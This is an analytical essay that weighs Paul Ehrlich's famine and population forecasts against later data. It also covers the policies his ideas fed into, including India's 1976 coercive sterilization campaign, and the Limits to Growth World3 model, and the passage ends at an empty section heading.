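The libertarian magazine Reason has long been hostile to Ehrlich, but most of the figures in Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* are standard ones:

| Measure | Around 1968 | Recent |
|---|---|---|
| World population | 3.5 billion | 8.3 billion (2026) |
| Deaths per 1,000 people per year | 12 | 8 (2023) |
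| Life expectancy at birth | 57 years | 73 years (2023) |
| Undernourished share of people in developing countries | 37% (1969–71) | 8.2% (2024) |

Reason also reports that daily calories available per person have risen by more than a third since the 1960s. The 8.2% in the last row matches the United Nations estimate for the whole world, including rich countries, so the fall within developing countries, though still very large, is probably somewhat smaller than the table suggests.

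The death rate is the best test of the forecast because it does not depend on the definition of starvation. Hungry people often die of diseases that a well-fed person would survive, so estimates of deaths from starvation vary widely. Ehrlich cited both the figure of 3.5 million for the whole world and a magazine's estimate that malnutrition killed five million children a year in India alone. Counting every death that hunger hastened can still give large totals. The historian in The Conversation puts deaths from malnutrition among young children at about 8,500 a day, or roughly three million a year.

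But Ehrlich had predicted a jump in deaths from all causes. An extra 200 million famine deaths during the 1970s would have meant 20 million a year in a world of about four billion, enough to raise the death rate from 12 per thousand to about 17. Instead the rate fell in the 1970s and again in the 1980s, partly because fast-growing populations have many young people, who seldom die. Life expectancy, which isn't affected by a population's age mix, rose by 16 years.

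Famines did strike in those decades, including those in Bangladesh in 1974 and Ethiopia in the mid-1980s, but they killed far fewer people than Ehrlich forecast. Even Population Connection, an advocacy group that Ehrlich co-founded, concedes this. Its writer Nater (2026), in *The response to Paul Ehrlich's death reveals how growthism has brainwashed the world*, puts famine deaths since the late 1960s at several million. If that means five million, Ehrlich's forecast for a single decade was at least 40 times too high.

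Ehrlich's forecast of population growth was much more accurate. A population of 3.5 billion that doubles in 37 years reaches seven billion in 2005, and the world got there around 2011. The growth he feared mostly happened, and farmers fed the additional people better than their parents had been fed. As Bauch notes, the growth rate had peaked in the mid-1960s, just when Ehrlich was working on the book. Ehrlich mocked people who saw falling birth rates as a turning point, comparing them to someone who takes a slightly milder December night as a sign of spring. According to Reason, the United Nations now expects the population to peak at just over ten billion around 2080.

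### The new wheat and rice

The Green Revolution was a campaign by governments and research institutes to supply farmers in poor countries with high-yielding wheat and rice, along with the fertilizer, water and pesticides these varieties needed. Traditional varieties grow tall, and a lot of fertilizer makes their heads so heavy that the stalks fall over before the harvest. Breeders such as the American agronomist Norman Borlaug, who worked in Mexico, produced short plants with stiff stems that could hold up heavier heads, so farmers could use more fertilizer and harvest more grain. Some of the new varieties also ripened quickly enough for farmers to grow more than one crop a year.

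Rice yields in poor countries had plenty of room to rise. According to Ehrlich, farmers there were getting 1,000 to 1,500 pounds per acre, while farmers in countries such as Japan and the United States got 4,000 to 6,000. He thought the new grains could at least double yields under the right conditions, and he called them the most promising current program for reducing the scale of the famines. He reported an estimate by Lester Brown, an American agricultural official, that farmers had planted 16 million acres with them in the 1967–68 season and might plant twice as much the next year.

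Ehrlich had reasons for not relying on them. Brown, though enthusiastic, had warned that many farmers lacked irrigation or credit and that bigger harvests might lower prices and so discourage planting. The plant pathologist William Paddock worried that India was planting Mexican wheat on a huge scale after very little testing, and that a change in the weather might expose it to an unknown disease. Ehrlich concluded that it would be a few years before anyone could judge the new seeds, and that until then it would be wise to accept the pessimistic estimates.

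That was reasonable advice for someone deciding how much grain to store, who can prepare for the worst case without believing it will happen. But in the prologue Ehrlich presented the worst case as a certainty, although by his own account the evidence on the seeds wasn't in yet. Forty years later, in Publishers Weekly's *PW Talks with Paul and Anne Ehrlich*, he said the Green Revolution had succeeded better than he and Anne expected.

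Alarm at the book is very unlikely to have prevented the famine it predicted. Breeders developed the new varieties in the 1950s and 1960s, and farmers were growing them on millions of acres before the book appeared. Smaller families could not have prevented famine in the 1970s either, since Ehrlich himself wrote that population control would take decades to have an effect. The book may have led a few governments to act sooner after 1968, but larger harvests already gave farmers a better reason to switch. People who warned of hunger in the 1940s and 1950s have a stronger claim to credit, because they could have helped persuade governments and foundations to pay for the research.

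Borlaug shared much of Ehrlich's worry. Bauch recounts that when Borlaug accepted the Nobel Peace Prize in 1970, he described the Green Revolution as a breathing space. Borlaug thought that it could supply enough food for the next three decades if fully carried out, but that the success would not last unless people also curbed population growth. His forecast was conditional, and much better than Ehrlich's. The three decades ended around 2000 without mass famine. By then birth rates had fallen in much of the world, so his condition was partly met, and nobody can say what would have happened if they had not fallen.

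### The bet with Julian Simon

Julian Simon, an economist at the University of Maryland, believed that resources would get cheaper because people would always find new supplies of a scarce material or a substitute for it. In 1980 he offered to bet on it. Ehrlich and his colleagues chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and put together an imaginary basket of the five metals worth $1,000 at 1980 prices. If the basket cost more in 1990, after adjustment for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if it cost less, Ehrlich would. Simon took the bigger risk, because prices could rise without limit, while Ehrlich could lose at most $1,000.

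In October 1990 Ehrlich mailed Simon a check for $576.07. All five metals had become cheaper, and the basket now cost about $424 in 1980 money. Its price had fallen almost 58% over the decade, while the world's population grew by more than 800 million.

Ehrlich later argued that the bet had measured the wrong thing, and Kovarik reports that Ehrlich would have preferred an environmental measure from the start. Luck also played a part, because metal prices swing widely and the winner of a ten-year bet depends a good deal on the starting year. Kovarik writes that prices for the five metals had risen in the decades before 1980 and rose again in the 1990s. He doesn't say whether he adjusted for inflation, as the bet did, so his comparison doesn't show who would have won in those years. A decade of prices for five metals is weak evidence about whether the planet has limits, and no evidence about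 food.

The result does count against what Ehrlich wrote in 1974. If accessible supplies of many key minerals had been nearly exhausted by 1985, buyers would have bid up prices, and a basket of metals he helped choose should have shown some sign of it.

### Early or wrong?

The Ehrlichs never gave up the book's main argument. In *The Population Bomb Revisited*, Ehrlich and Ehrlich (2009) suggested that its basic message had become more important in the forty years since they wrote it. Paul Ehrlich also called the book "way too optimistic" that year, though he conceded that it had paid too little attention to overconsumption and inequality. His sympathizers often argue that he was early rather than wrong. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *The Vindication of a Public Scholar* (2009), for example, said that his predictions had not come true "yet".

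If this means that mass starvation is still coming, the defense works only by dropping the forecast's date, and the date mattered a great deal in 1968. Because he thought famine was close and unavoidable, Ehrlich endorsed a proposal by the brothers William and Paul Paddock to sort hungry countries as army doctors sort the wounded, and to stop sending food to those that could not be saved. The Paddocks thought India was probably beyond saving. If the American government had taken this advice, it would have stopped sending food to India shortly before the country became able to feed itself.

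Nater offers a better defense. She argues that the harm from feeding so many people fell on nature instead of on human lives. Modern farming is a leading cause of climate change, deforestation, water shortage and the loss of species. Researchers have also tried to set safe limits for nine natural processes that keep the Earth habitable, and they estimate that humanity has now crossed seven of those limits. This damage is real, and Ehrlich did write about the environment at length in 1968. He noted, for example, that burning coal and oil was strengthening the greenhouse effect.

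Nater goes too far, though, when she calls Ehrlich's warnings about environmental destruction, pandemics and nuclear war "pretty spot-on". In 1968 he wrote that nobody could yet predict whether pollution would heat or cool the planet, and he described a deadly new influenza as "not inconceivable". These were sensible worries, but he presented them only as possibilities, so his defenders can't count them as successful predictions if critics can't count his imaginary wars as failures.

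Ehrlich died in Palo Alto on 13 March 2026, aged 93. Reason claimed he was "never right", but the world's population doubled in close to the time he gave. Vox called him spectacularly wrong and linked the wider panic over population to coercive family planning in India and China. The Washington Post's editorial board complained that he had distracted people from real problems such as climate change, disease and war. Nater replied that Ehrlich had written about all of these.

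Friendlier writers tended to discuss Ehrlich's other work or cite the circumstances in his defense. Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died* (2026) focused on his research, especially a 1964 paper with Peter Raven on how plants and the insects that eat them shape each other's evolution. Kovarik judged the famine warnings overstated but plausible at the time, since older scientists such as the oceanographer Roger Revelle had voiced similar fears. Those fears made it reasonable to worry about famine in 1968, but they were a poor excuse for declaring it inevitable.

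Nater was angry that journalists had dwelt on the failed famine forecast, but she did not defend it. She called her organization's co-founder "the boy who cried wolf", after the fable in which the wolf finally comes, and she thinks mass deaths may still come too. But she concluded that too much doom-saying is counterproductive, and that environmentalists would do better to describe the good futures people could have.

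## What fear of population growth changed in policy

Governments were trying to slow population growth well before Ehrlich wrote about it. When *The Population Bomb* came out in May 1968, the United States had been paying for family planning abroad for about three years, and India had run a national program for more than a decade. Ehrlich gave these efforts a deadline and a large audience, and he proposed harsher measures.

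### American policy before and after the book

In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson promised to help deal with the "explosion in world population", and the government's foreign aid agency began a family planning program the same year (USAID, 2022). Some of Johnson's aides wanted to go further. In April 1965 one of them, Robert Komer, passed on an economist's estimate that money spent on slowing population growth could raise output per person 100 times as effectively as money spent on production (*Memorandum From Robert Komer of the National Security Council Staff*). Preventing a birth raises output per person at once because fewer people share the same output, whereas the child could not have added to output for many years. Komer suggested gradually using foreign aid as an incentive for poor countries to make a major effort at birth control.

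Congress pushed harder for family planning aid than President Johnson did. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on population policy recounts that 19 senators backed an amendment in April 1967 to spend $50 million a year on voluntary family planning abroad. Congress then set aside $35 million for the 1968 fiscal year, according to PAI's *Once Upon a Time* (2025), a history by an advocacy group whose founders had lobbied Johnson on the subject. The United Nations set up a trust fund for population work in 1967.

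Johnson also used grain to put pressure on India, but the surviving records are mostly about farming. After the crop failures of the mid-1960s, he released American wheat a few months at a time. Diplomats called this the "short-tether policy" in the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in India to the Department of State* and complained that it had made long-term planning in India impossible. The American Presidency Project (1966) reproduces a White House briefing on a $1 billion food program for India, in which officials discussed fertilizer plants and farm training but never mentioned births. That November, Johnson told his agriculture secretary in a call that he would not feed India for another year unless Congress did. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on grain for India records his complaints in that call, which concerned investment, fertilizer and the prices paid to farmers.

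The historian Gyan Prakash, in *The Prehistory of Turkman Gate*, is sure that the Americans used aid to promote population control. After meeting Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, President Johnson reported that her government agreed that food and population were linked problems. Soon after she got home, Gandhi accepted a committee's proposals for getting more women to use contraceptive coils. But no record of their conversation exists, so Prakash's case rests on Johnson's own account and the timing. If Johnson did use aid this way, he did so two years before Ehrlich published *The Population Bomb*.

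The book had its clearest effect on public opinion. In 1968 Ehrlich founded the campaign group Zero Population Growth with Richard Bowers and Charles Remington (Nater 2026, *Population Connection's statement on Paul Ehrlich's passing*). The group won tens of thousands of members within a few years, and Ehrlich's appearances on *The Tonight Show* brought its message to millions of people outside it. This probably helped to keep Congress interested. In *Foremost Achievements of USAID's Population Program, 1966-1979*, Ravenholt dates the large and growing sums from Congress to the years after 1968. He ran the program and was well placed to know, but the timing alone doesn't show how much of the increase was due to Ehrlich and how much to senators who were already asking for more.

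President Richard Nixon sent Congress a message on population growth in July 1969 and later signed a law creating a national commission on it. The commission's chair, John D. Rockefeller III, had worked on population since founding the Population Council, a research and advisory body, in 1952. He had also helped lead a similar committee for Johnson, according to EBSCO's *Family Planning Services and Population Research Act Extends Reproductive Rights*. In 1972 the commission recommended that the country plan for a stable population and make abortion easier to obtain, but Nixon publicly rejected its advice on abortion. The historian in The Conversation thinks that Ehrlich made radical views on population easier to hold, but that his book's impact was fleeting and may have harmed the movement.

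### What Ehrlich wanted governments to do

Ehrlich wanted population growth to fall to zero or below, starting in the United States so that Americans could tell others to do the same. He proposed replacing the tax allowance for children with a penalty that added $600 to a family's taxable income for each of the first two children and $1,200 for each one after that. A couple with ten children and an income of $25,000 would pay tax on $35,800. He also proposed luxury taxes on cribs and diapers, cash prizes for couples who stayed childless for five years, and lotteries open only to the childless. He exempted the poor from the harshest of these measures. He also wanted sex education in schools and a legal right to abortion with a doctor's approval.

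Some of Ehrlich's colleagues favored putting sterilizing drugs in the water supply and rationing the antidote. No such drug existed, and Ehrlich thought society would probably dissolve before any government managed this. But he wanted a powerful new federal department to fund research that might lead to such a drug.

Ehrlich was harsher about other countries. He saw "no rational choice" but to adopt some form of triage, the Paddock brothers' plan for choosing which hungry countries would get American food. Under their plan, Libya would get none because it had oil and could buy its own grain. Pakistan would get some because it might become self-sufficient with help, and India would probably get none. Ehrlich also suggested aiding some parts of India and not others, if someone could stop people from moving between them.

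No government adopted food-aid triage, and Congress never enacted Ehrlich's tax on children. Johnson's short tether resembled triage in that India had to wait for its grain, but he kept sending it, and he wanted India to grow more food. Officials at the 1966 briefing reported that India hoped to feed itself by 1971.

Sripati Chandrasekhar, a demographer who became India's health minister in 1967, wanted to sterilize every man with three or more children. The Indian cabinet refused. Ehrlich thought the United States should have pressed India to go ahead and should have sent helicopters, surgical instruments and doctors to help. He called this "coercion in a good cause". Eight years later the Indian government carried out something close to Chandrasekhar's plan.

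### How India came to sterilize eight million people in a year

Indian officials were paying people to be sterilized long before the Emergency. In the early 1960s, Maharashtra state ran vasectomy camps because a surgeon could operate on a man in fifteen minutes under local anesthetic. The camps had a carnival atmosphere meant to build group pressure. In 1966 the national government began giving the states 30 rupees for each vasectomy, 40 for each female sterilization and 11 for each contraceptive coil. The states decided how to divide the money among patients, staff and the "motivators" who brought patients in.

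During the Bihar famine of 1966–67, 100,000 people in the state accepted sterilization or a coil, and 200,000 did the next year. Most chose sterilization, which paid more. Prakash, following the political scientist Marika Vicziany, argues that hungry people who agreed to an operation for the money had not chosen freely. Some states also used penalties. Kerala and Mysore began denying maternity leave to government employees with three or more children.

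In June 1975 a court convicted Indira Gandhi of electoral malpractice, which put her hold on office in doubt. On 25 June she declared a national emergency, under which the government jailed opponents without trial and censored the press. Her son Sanjay, who held no government post, took up five personal causes: family planning, planting trees, ending dowries, teaching people to read and abolishing caste. Outlook India's *Emergency Mass Sterilisations* quotes the historian Ramachandra Guha as observing that the last four were too humdrum to make anyone a charismatic leader. Sanjay toured the districts and pushed local officials to meet their family planning targets.

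*Coercive Policies and the Persistence of Violence* (Singh and Vincent, 2026) describes the sterilization campaign the government launched in April 1976. The central government gave each state a quota and tied some of the state's funding to results. State governments withheld pay and promotions from employees, including schoolteachers, until they were sterilized or brought in enough other people. Households needed a sterilization certificate to get housing, irrigation water, ration cards or treatment at a public clinic. Officers who met their targets could win gold medals. In some places the police used weapons and tear gas to force men into the sterilization camps.

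India's government set a target of 4.3 million sterilizations for 1976–77, and its staff carried out 8.3 million. Of these, 6.2 million were vasectomies, up from 1.5 million the year before. In September 1976 alone, they sterilized 1.7 million people. Scroll.in's *Why is the burden of sterilisation on women in India* quotes a surgeon, Arvind Bhopalkar, who remembered an official so eager to round up men that he brought in another doctor's father. Bhopalkar let unmarried and childless men slip away.

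Live History India's article *India's Experiment With Compulsory Sterilisation* reports that resistance led to more than a dozen deaths in Old Delhi, where police fired on people protesting against slum clearance and sterilization, and more than 50 in Muzaffarnagar. Botched operations and infections also killed hundreds of men, and possibly thousands.

Indira Gandhi called an election in 1977 and lost heavily, in large part because of anger over the sterilizations. The number of operations fell to about 500,000 the following year. Later governments relied mainly on sterilizing women, sometimes in the same kind of camp. In 2014, more than a dozen women died after operations at a camp in Chhattisgarh.

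### What the campaign achieved

Despite the many sterilizations, researchers have not found that the campaign reduced births. Singh and Vincent compared districts where the share of sterilized couples rose sharply in 1976–77 with districts where it rose less, before and after the campaign. They found no evidence that fertility fell in the districts with the sharper rise, though their comparison could have missed a fall that was equally large everywhere. The operations might have prevented few births because an official with a quota got the same credit for sterilizing a grandfather, who was probably not going to have more children, as for sterilizing a newlywed.

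Singh and Vincent also found that murders rose by about 17% and reported rapes by about 33% in the harder-hit districts relative to the others, and that the differences lasted for decades. They suggest that the humiliation of the men and lasting changes in attitudes to women may explain the increases. These findings are less certain because the government did not choose districts at random, and reports of rape depend on whether women are willing to go to the police.

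The sterilizations also damaged health services. Pelras and Renk (2022), in *When Sterilizations Lower Immunizations*, found that families in areas with excessive sterilizations later had fewer children vaccinated and gave birth in hospitals less often. People who had seen officials use clinics to coerce patients had good reason to stay away. Voluntary family planning suffered too, since it depended on the same clinics, and Indian politicians avoided the subject for years.

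### How much of this was Ehrlich's doing?

The Breakthrough Institute, a California think tank that favors technological answers to environmental problems, places much of the blame on Ehrlich. According to its *Paul Ehrlich Was Wrong About India*, his 1968 book created a climate of fear, policymakers and philanthropists joined in, and Douglas Ensminger, the Ford Foundation's representative in Delhi, built population control into the Indian state. This account gets the order of events wrong, because Ensminger had been in Delhi since the early 1950s. In 1955 he persuaded a reluctant health minister to hear from American experts, and India set up its Central Family Planning Board the next year. By 1965, a visitor from the Population Council had heard from several Indians that their government did whatever Ford told it to do in family planning. Ensminger left India in 1970, five years before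 the Emergency.

The wider population movement bears much more responsibility. Prakash draws on the historian Matthew Connelly, who traces Indian population control to an international project that began decades before the Emergency. The Population Council, the Ford Foundation and the World Bank had all recommended paying people to accept sterilization before India adopted the idea in 1966. The World Bank also provided $66 million for sterilization programs in India between 1972 and 1980, although that figure doesn't separate out money for coerced operations. Population control also had early support within India. Indian economists had called for lower birth rates in the 1930s, and in 1940 a planning committee of the Congress party worried that the upper castes would use contraception and the "inferior social strata" would not.

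Indian politics explains why the campaign became so extreme in 1976. Officials had sterilized 3.1 million men in 1972–73 using the same camps and local targets, but without an emergency. They doubled that number in 1976, when the press was censored, opponents were in jail, and people found it much harder to refuse or complain. Sanjay's ambition was only part of the cause. The historian Rebecca Williams argues in *Storming the Citadels of Poverty* (2014), based on the archive of the official inquiry, that the government saw family planning as a technical fix for poverty. Economists and planners had long treated population control as a precondition for development, so when Indira Gandhi promised to end poverty, sterilization was the obvious program to expand.

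Prakash describes Ehrlich only as a writer who set an anxious tone for foreign campaigners, and names no Indian official who acted because of him. The Emergency sterilizations would very probably have happened without *The Population Bomb*. Ehrlich is still responsible for telling millions of readers that the United States should help a government sterilize men against their will.

### Did voluntary programs do better?

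Defenders of family planning can point to a much better record where people were free to refuse. Kaufman and Pincombe, in *USAID's Family Planning and Reproductive Health Program*, report that fewer than 20 million people used modern contraception in 84 countries that USAID has worked with when the program began in 1965. About 435 million do now, an increase far faster than population growth in those countries. Ravenholt, USAID's first population director, concentrated on supplying contraceptives to couples who already wanted smaller families. The Center for Global Development (2006) called this approach demonstrably effective.

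These figures show that people wanted contraceptives, but not how much the programs lowered fertility. Parents also choose smaller families when more of their children survive and when they can earn more by staying in school or moving to a city. Gulf News' *A population control policy stuck in the past* attributes the fall in India's fertility mainly to such progress. Better evidence of the programs' effect comes from Matlab, a rural area of Bangladesh, where health workers began bringing contraceptives to women's homes in about half the villages in 1977. Within five years, fertility in those villages was about 15% lower than in the others. Voluntary programs therefore seem to have sped up a decline that also had other causes, and they let women decide how many children to have.

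Ehrlich had little patience with such programs. He wrote that well-spaced children would starve just as surely as unplanned ones.

### Urgency as an excuse

Ehrlich admitted that his plans for other countries sounded callous, but asked readers to "remember the alternative". Almost any measure looks mild compared with hundreds of millions of deaths, and anyone who objects seems to be choosing those deaths. Asoka Mehta, India's planning minister in the 1960s, argued similarly, calling population growth an enemy at the gate and saying that in a war some people get hurt. Ford Foundation staff wrote in 1970 that the urgency of the problem might well justify measures that seemed harsh, including compulsory sterilization.

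Nater reports that Ehrlich later answered the charge of coercion by saying he had wanted people to act early and voluntarily, so that nature would not impose something worse. That describes part of the book, but in the passage about Chandrasekhar's plan, Ehrlich wanted the US government to press for compulsion even though persuasion was still possible.

The forecast of famine could justify compulsion only if the famine was nearly certain and compulsion could prevent it. Ehrlich was wrong about the famine, and even by his own account birth control would have worked too slowly to prevent it. Sterilizing a father of three in 1968 would have saved very little grain by 1975. If famine was near, that was a reason to grow and store more food, but Ehrlich used it to argue for controlling births by force.

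An exaggerated deadline can make harmful measures look necessary, but people who believe the deadline can still reject those measures. According to the State Department, leaders of both parties in Congress in 1967 and 1968 expected serious food shortages within a few years, yet they insisted that American money go only to voluntary birth control programs. This rule would have done very little harm even if the shortages had come, because no birth control program could have worked in time to prevent them.

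## 1972: how The Limits to Growth modelled collapse

Ehrlich extrapolated a few trends and relied on his own judgment of where they led. Four years later, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used a computer model to study similar worries. The team had to write each assumption as an equation, so critics could point to the ones they thought were wrong.

The Club of Rome commissioned the study. Aurelio Peccei, an Italian industrialist who worked with Fiat and Olivetti, started the club in 1968 after a meeting in Rome of thirty scientists, economists, officials and businessmen. Its members, about seventy by 1972, believed that poverty, pollution, unemployment and other problems were too entangled for governments to solve one at a time. According to *Limits to Growth Revisited* (Hecox, 1976), Peccei was used to experts managing businesses rationally and wanted to approach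 the world's problems similarly.

Jay Forrester of MIT offered him a method called system dynamics, which simulates how the parts of a factory or a city affect one another over time. Forrester had designed air defense systems before spending nearly fifteen years developing the method. He spoke to the club in June 1970 and built a first model of the world within weeks. The club then set up a one-year, $250,000 project at MIT, with money from the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany. Forrester published his own version, World2, in his book *World Dynamics*. His colleague Dennis Meadows led the team of seventeen that expanded it into World3, and Donella Meadows drafted the report.

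### How World3 works

World3 tracks five main quantities: population, capital, food, nonrenewable resources and pollution. Capital includes schools, hospitals and farm machinery as well as factories. The team treated the world as a single place, with one average population, one class of long-lived pollutants and one generalized resource standing for every mineral and fuel.

Feedback loops, chains of causes that lead back to their starting point, connect these quantities. Two of these loops drive growth. More people have more children, who later become parents, and more factories produce more goods, some of which are machines for new factories. Population grows exponentially as long as births exceed deaths, and industry does so as long as investment in new machines exceeds the loss of old ones to wear.

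Growth in one part of the model then causes trouble in others:

- A larger population leaves less food for each person, which raises the death rate unless farms get more capital.
- Industry uses up resources, and the poorer ores that remain take more capital to extract.
- Industry and farming release pollution, which shortens lives and reduces harvests.
- Rising output per person eventually leads parents to want fewer children, but this change can take a generation or two.

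The second of these links causes the collapse in the team's main run. *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* (Turner, 2008) reports that extracting resources takes 5% of industrial capital until nearly half of the original stock is gone. The share then rises steeply, reaching 60% when a quarter of the stock remains.

The model also contains long delays. A newborn takes about fifteen years to become old enough to have children. Some carcinogens may take twenty years to travel through the environment and make people ill. Even after couples start having only two children, the population can keep growing for up to seventy years, because so many young people have yet to become parents.

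Delays are dangerous mainly when growth is fast. Suppose a pollutant harms people twenty years after factories release it, and emissions grow by 5% a year. By the time doctors notice the harm from unsafe emissions, emissions are already about 2.7 times the safe level. With 1% annual growth, they would be only 22% above it.

Growth and delay are enough to make a population overshoot its limit, after which it might fall back a little and settle, or swing above and below the limit. It collapses only if the overshoot lowers the limit itself. Deer without predators, for example, can overgraze their range until it supports fewer deer than before. In World3, people similarly erode farmland and use up resources while there are too many of them.

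### What happened in the runs

For the standard run, the team started the model in 1900, checked that it roughly matched history up to 1970, and ran it to 2100 assuming no major change in how people behaved. In 1970 about 95% of the resources were still in the ground, enough for 250 years at that year's rate of use. But use kept growing, and extraction took more and more capital until too little was left to replace worn-out machines, and industry shrank. Farms and hospitals lost the fertilizer and equipment they had come to depend on. Population kept rising for a while because of delays in the model, then fell as hunger and poor medical care pushed up the death rate.

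The team deliberately left the dates vague. In their April 1972 New York Times review of *The Limits to Growth*, Peter Passell, Marc Roberts and Leonard Ross dated the start of the fall in income per person to around 2020 and the fall in population to a few decades later. Turner places the general collapse around the middle of the twenty-first century.

Next, the team doubled the resources. Industry grew for perhaps a decade or two longer than in the standard run and reached a higher peak, but at that size it released more pollution than the environment could absorb. Harvests fell, the death rate jumped, and population dropped around the middle of the century. Industry also used up most of the extra resources.

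The team then gave the model one technical improvement after another, starting in 1975. Each one removed the limit that had stopped growth in an earlier run, and growth continued until it reached another:

| What the team assumed | What stopped growth |
|---|---|
| No major change (standard run) | Shortage of resources |
| Twice the resources | Pollution |
| Also recycling, so industry needs a quarter as much new material | Pollution |
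| Also pollution per unit of output cut to a quarter | Shortage of food |
| Also crop yields doubled | Pollution |
| Perfect birth control instead of doubled yields | Shortage of food, about 20 years later |
| All of these together | Eroded land, scarce resources and pollution, before 2100 |

Technical improvements alone did not prevent collapse in any of these runs. Holding population constant did not prevent it either, because industry kept growing.

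In the stabilized run, the team stopped population growth by setting births equal to deaths from 1975. They let capital grow until 1990, after which investment only replaced what wore out. They also kept the recycling and pollution controls, shifted spending from goods to services, protected the soil and made machines last longer. Population then stayed slightly above its 1970 level until 2100. People had more than twice as much food as the average person in 1970 and lived to nearly 70. Their average income was about $1,800, half the American average at the time but three times the world average.

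A government cannot simply order births to equal deaths, so the team tried a milder version in which couples had perfect birth control and wanted two children. Population grew much larger before it settled, and people were poorer than in the first stabilized run, though still better off than in 1970. When the team delayed the same policies from 1975 to 2000, the simulated world used as many resources in those 25 years as it would have used in 125 years with the earlier start. The team ran the comparison to show that waiting would leave fewer choices, and did not expect anyone to introduce the policies suddenly in 1975.

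### Prediction "only in the most limited sense"

*The Limits to Growth* describes its results as predictions "only in the most limited sense of the word". The team compared them to predicting the path of a ball thrown into the air. Anyone can say that the ball will rise, slow down and fall, but saying where and when it will land takes precise measurements. The team claimed to know only the general course of the world economy, and left the vertical scales off their graphs to discourage readers from reading exact numbers from them. They also warned that the model was valid only until growth ended, since people would surely change their behavior once a collapse began.

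The team drew much bolder conclusions. It wrote that if trends continued unchanged, growth would reach its limits within a hundred years, and that the most probable result was "a rather sudden and uncontrollable decline in both population and industrial capacity". After describing the standard run, it wrote that without major change, growth "will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest". This is a conditional forecast with a deadline of about 2070. Like the fall of the ball, the end of growth can be predicted without exact numbers. But "certainly" was too strong, because people had seen many balls fall and had never seen a world economy reach its limits.

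The publicity conveyed little of the team's caution. Potomac Associates, the research group that published the book, hired a public relations firm to prepare press releases and arranged a symposium at the Smithsonian Institution in Washington on 2 March 1972. Xerox paid for the symposium, which 250 guests attended. Members of the Club of Rome had already told reporters that a computer study predicted disaster unless people radically changed course. According to Hecox, the popular press concentrated on the book's predictions of collapse. In the Guardian, *Predicament of Man* (Tucker, 1972) introduced extracts from the book and placed it among the very rare documents that "may change the course of mankind".

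Passell and his co-reviewers noted that the book's press agents called it a "rediscovery of the laws of nature". The team did not write the press releases, but Dennis Meadows presented the findings at the symposium, and the whole team benefited from the attention. American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* puts the book's sales at 10 million copies.

### The table of reserves

Critics of the book most often cite its table of nineteen minerals and fuels. For each one, the team listed how many years the known reserves would last at the current rate of use, a number they called the static index. They then recalculated it assuming that use would keep growing at its current rate.

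To derive the formula for the second number, the exponential index, let *s* be the static index in years and *r* the annual growth rate of use. If people use one unit of the resource this year, the reserves are *s* units, and use after *t* years is e^(rt) units a year.

- Total use over *T* years is the sum of all those yearly amounts, (e^(rT) − 1) / r.
- The reserves run out when total use equals *s*, so e^(rT) = 1 + rs.
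- Taking logarithms gives T = ln(1 + rs) / r.

With *s* = 100 years and *r* = 3%, this gives ln(4) / 0.03, or about 46 years. With five times the reserves it gives ln(16) / 0.03, or about 92 years, which is only twice as long. The formula also helps to explain why doubling the resources in World3 added so little time. If use grows by 4% a year, a 250-year supply lasts about 60 years and a 500-year supply about 76.

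Some of the team's results were:

| Resource | Years at constant use | Years with growing use | Years with growing use and five times the reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 11 | 9 | 29 |
| Tin | 17 | 15 | 61 |
| Petroleum | 31 | 20 | 50 |
| Copper | 36 | 21 | 48 |
| Aluminum | 100 | 31 | 55 |
| Chromium | 420 | 95 | 154 |

A reader who adds the third column to 1970 gets a list of dates, with gold running out in 1979, tin in 1985, oil in 1990 and copper in 1991. None of them ran out. (Tin was one of the five metals in Ehrlich's bet with Simon, and it got cheaper.)

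Reading the table this way confuses reserves with the total amount in the ground. Reserves are only the deposits that companies have found and can mine at a profit with current methods. Companies have little reason to look for ore they won't need for fifty years, so a mineral's reserves can stay at a few decades' supply for a very long time even as mining continues. The calculation also assumes that use grows at the same rate until the last ton, although rising prices would slow that growth long before then.

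The table also mattered less to the forecast of collapse than many critics have supposed. World3 used a single generalized resource with a 250-year supply, not the much shorter lifetimes of gold or oil, so the failure of those dates is not evidence against the standard run. Turner complains that journal articles, textbooks and newspapers have also falsely claimed that the book predicted a general collapse by 2000.

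But the team did invite some of the confusion. They wrote that, if consumption kept growing at the same rate, the exponential index "gives the probable lifetime of each resource" and copper "would actually last only 21 years". "Probable lifetime" was a bad name for a number that assumed no new discoveries. They also opened the discussion with a government report's warning that silver, tin and uranium might be scarce by the end of the century, and they advised against relying on new discoveries. Still, they included the column that assumed five times the reserves and explained after the table that real supplies depend on much more complicated factors, so a careful reader had no excuse for treating the numbers as dates.

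The oil crisis soon made the table look more accurate than it was. Nordhaus (1992), a Yale economist and one of the study's leading critics, recalled that soaring oil prices after 1973 helped the debate over growth find an eager audience. Those prices rose because exporting countries restricted supply, so they were weak evidence of how much oil was left.

### Prices and substitutes

The book soon drew many attacks. According to The New York Review of Books, critics with links to the World Bank, the journal Nature and the British government argued that price changes and technical progress could prevent a catastrophe. World3 has no prices. When a metal becomes scarce in the real world, its price rises, so users waste less of it and switch to other materials, mining companies look for more, and inventors have a reason to find ways to do without it. Passell and his co-reviewers thought leaving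 this out made the team far too pessimistic about resources.

The team could reply that they had studied prices separately, in a more detailed model of a single metal, chromium, which included extraction costs, better mining technology and substitution. In that model, chromium stayed cheap for decades, then became expensive, and users turned to other metals. Mining almost stopped after 125 years, with about 5% of the ore left. The simple formula had given 95 years, so prices and technology added about thirty. Doubling the reserves added only another twenty years. In World3, the growing share of capital that goes into extraction acts partly like a rising price, because it makes scarce resources costly.

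The Limits to Growth included rising costs in its chromium model, which is a good answer to the charge that it overlooked the cost of scarcity. But high prices also fund inventions that nobody has thought of yet. The model assumed that mining technology would eventually fall behind rising costs, which is what the economists disputed.

The complaint about substitution was only partly fair. The team treated all minerals and fuels as one resource, in effect assuming that any of them could replace any other, so a shortage of tin alone could not stop the model's economy. But they did not let the economy grow indefinitely without using more of that resource, for example by relying on sunlight. An early critic, writing in Resources (*Limits to the Growth Debate*), thought the study underrated substitution and overrated the cost of controlling pollution. He still took its general thrust seriously,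 and thought some of its conclusions might be right for the wrong reasons.

### Did the assumptions guarantee collapse?

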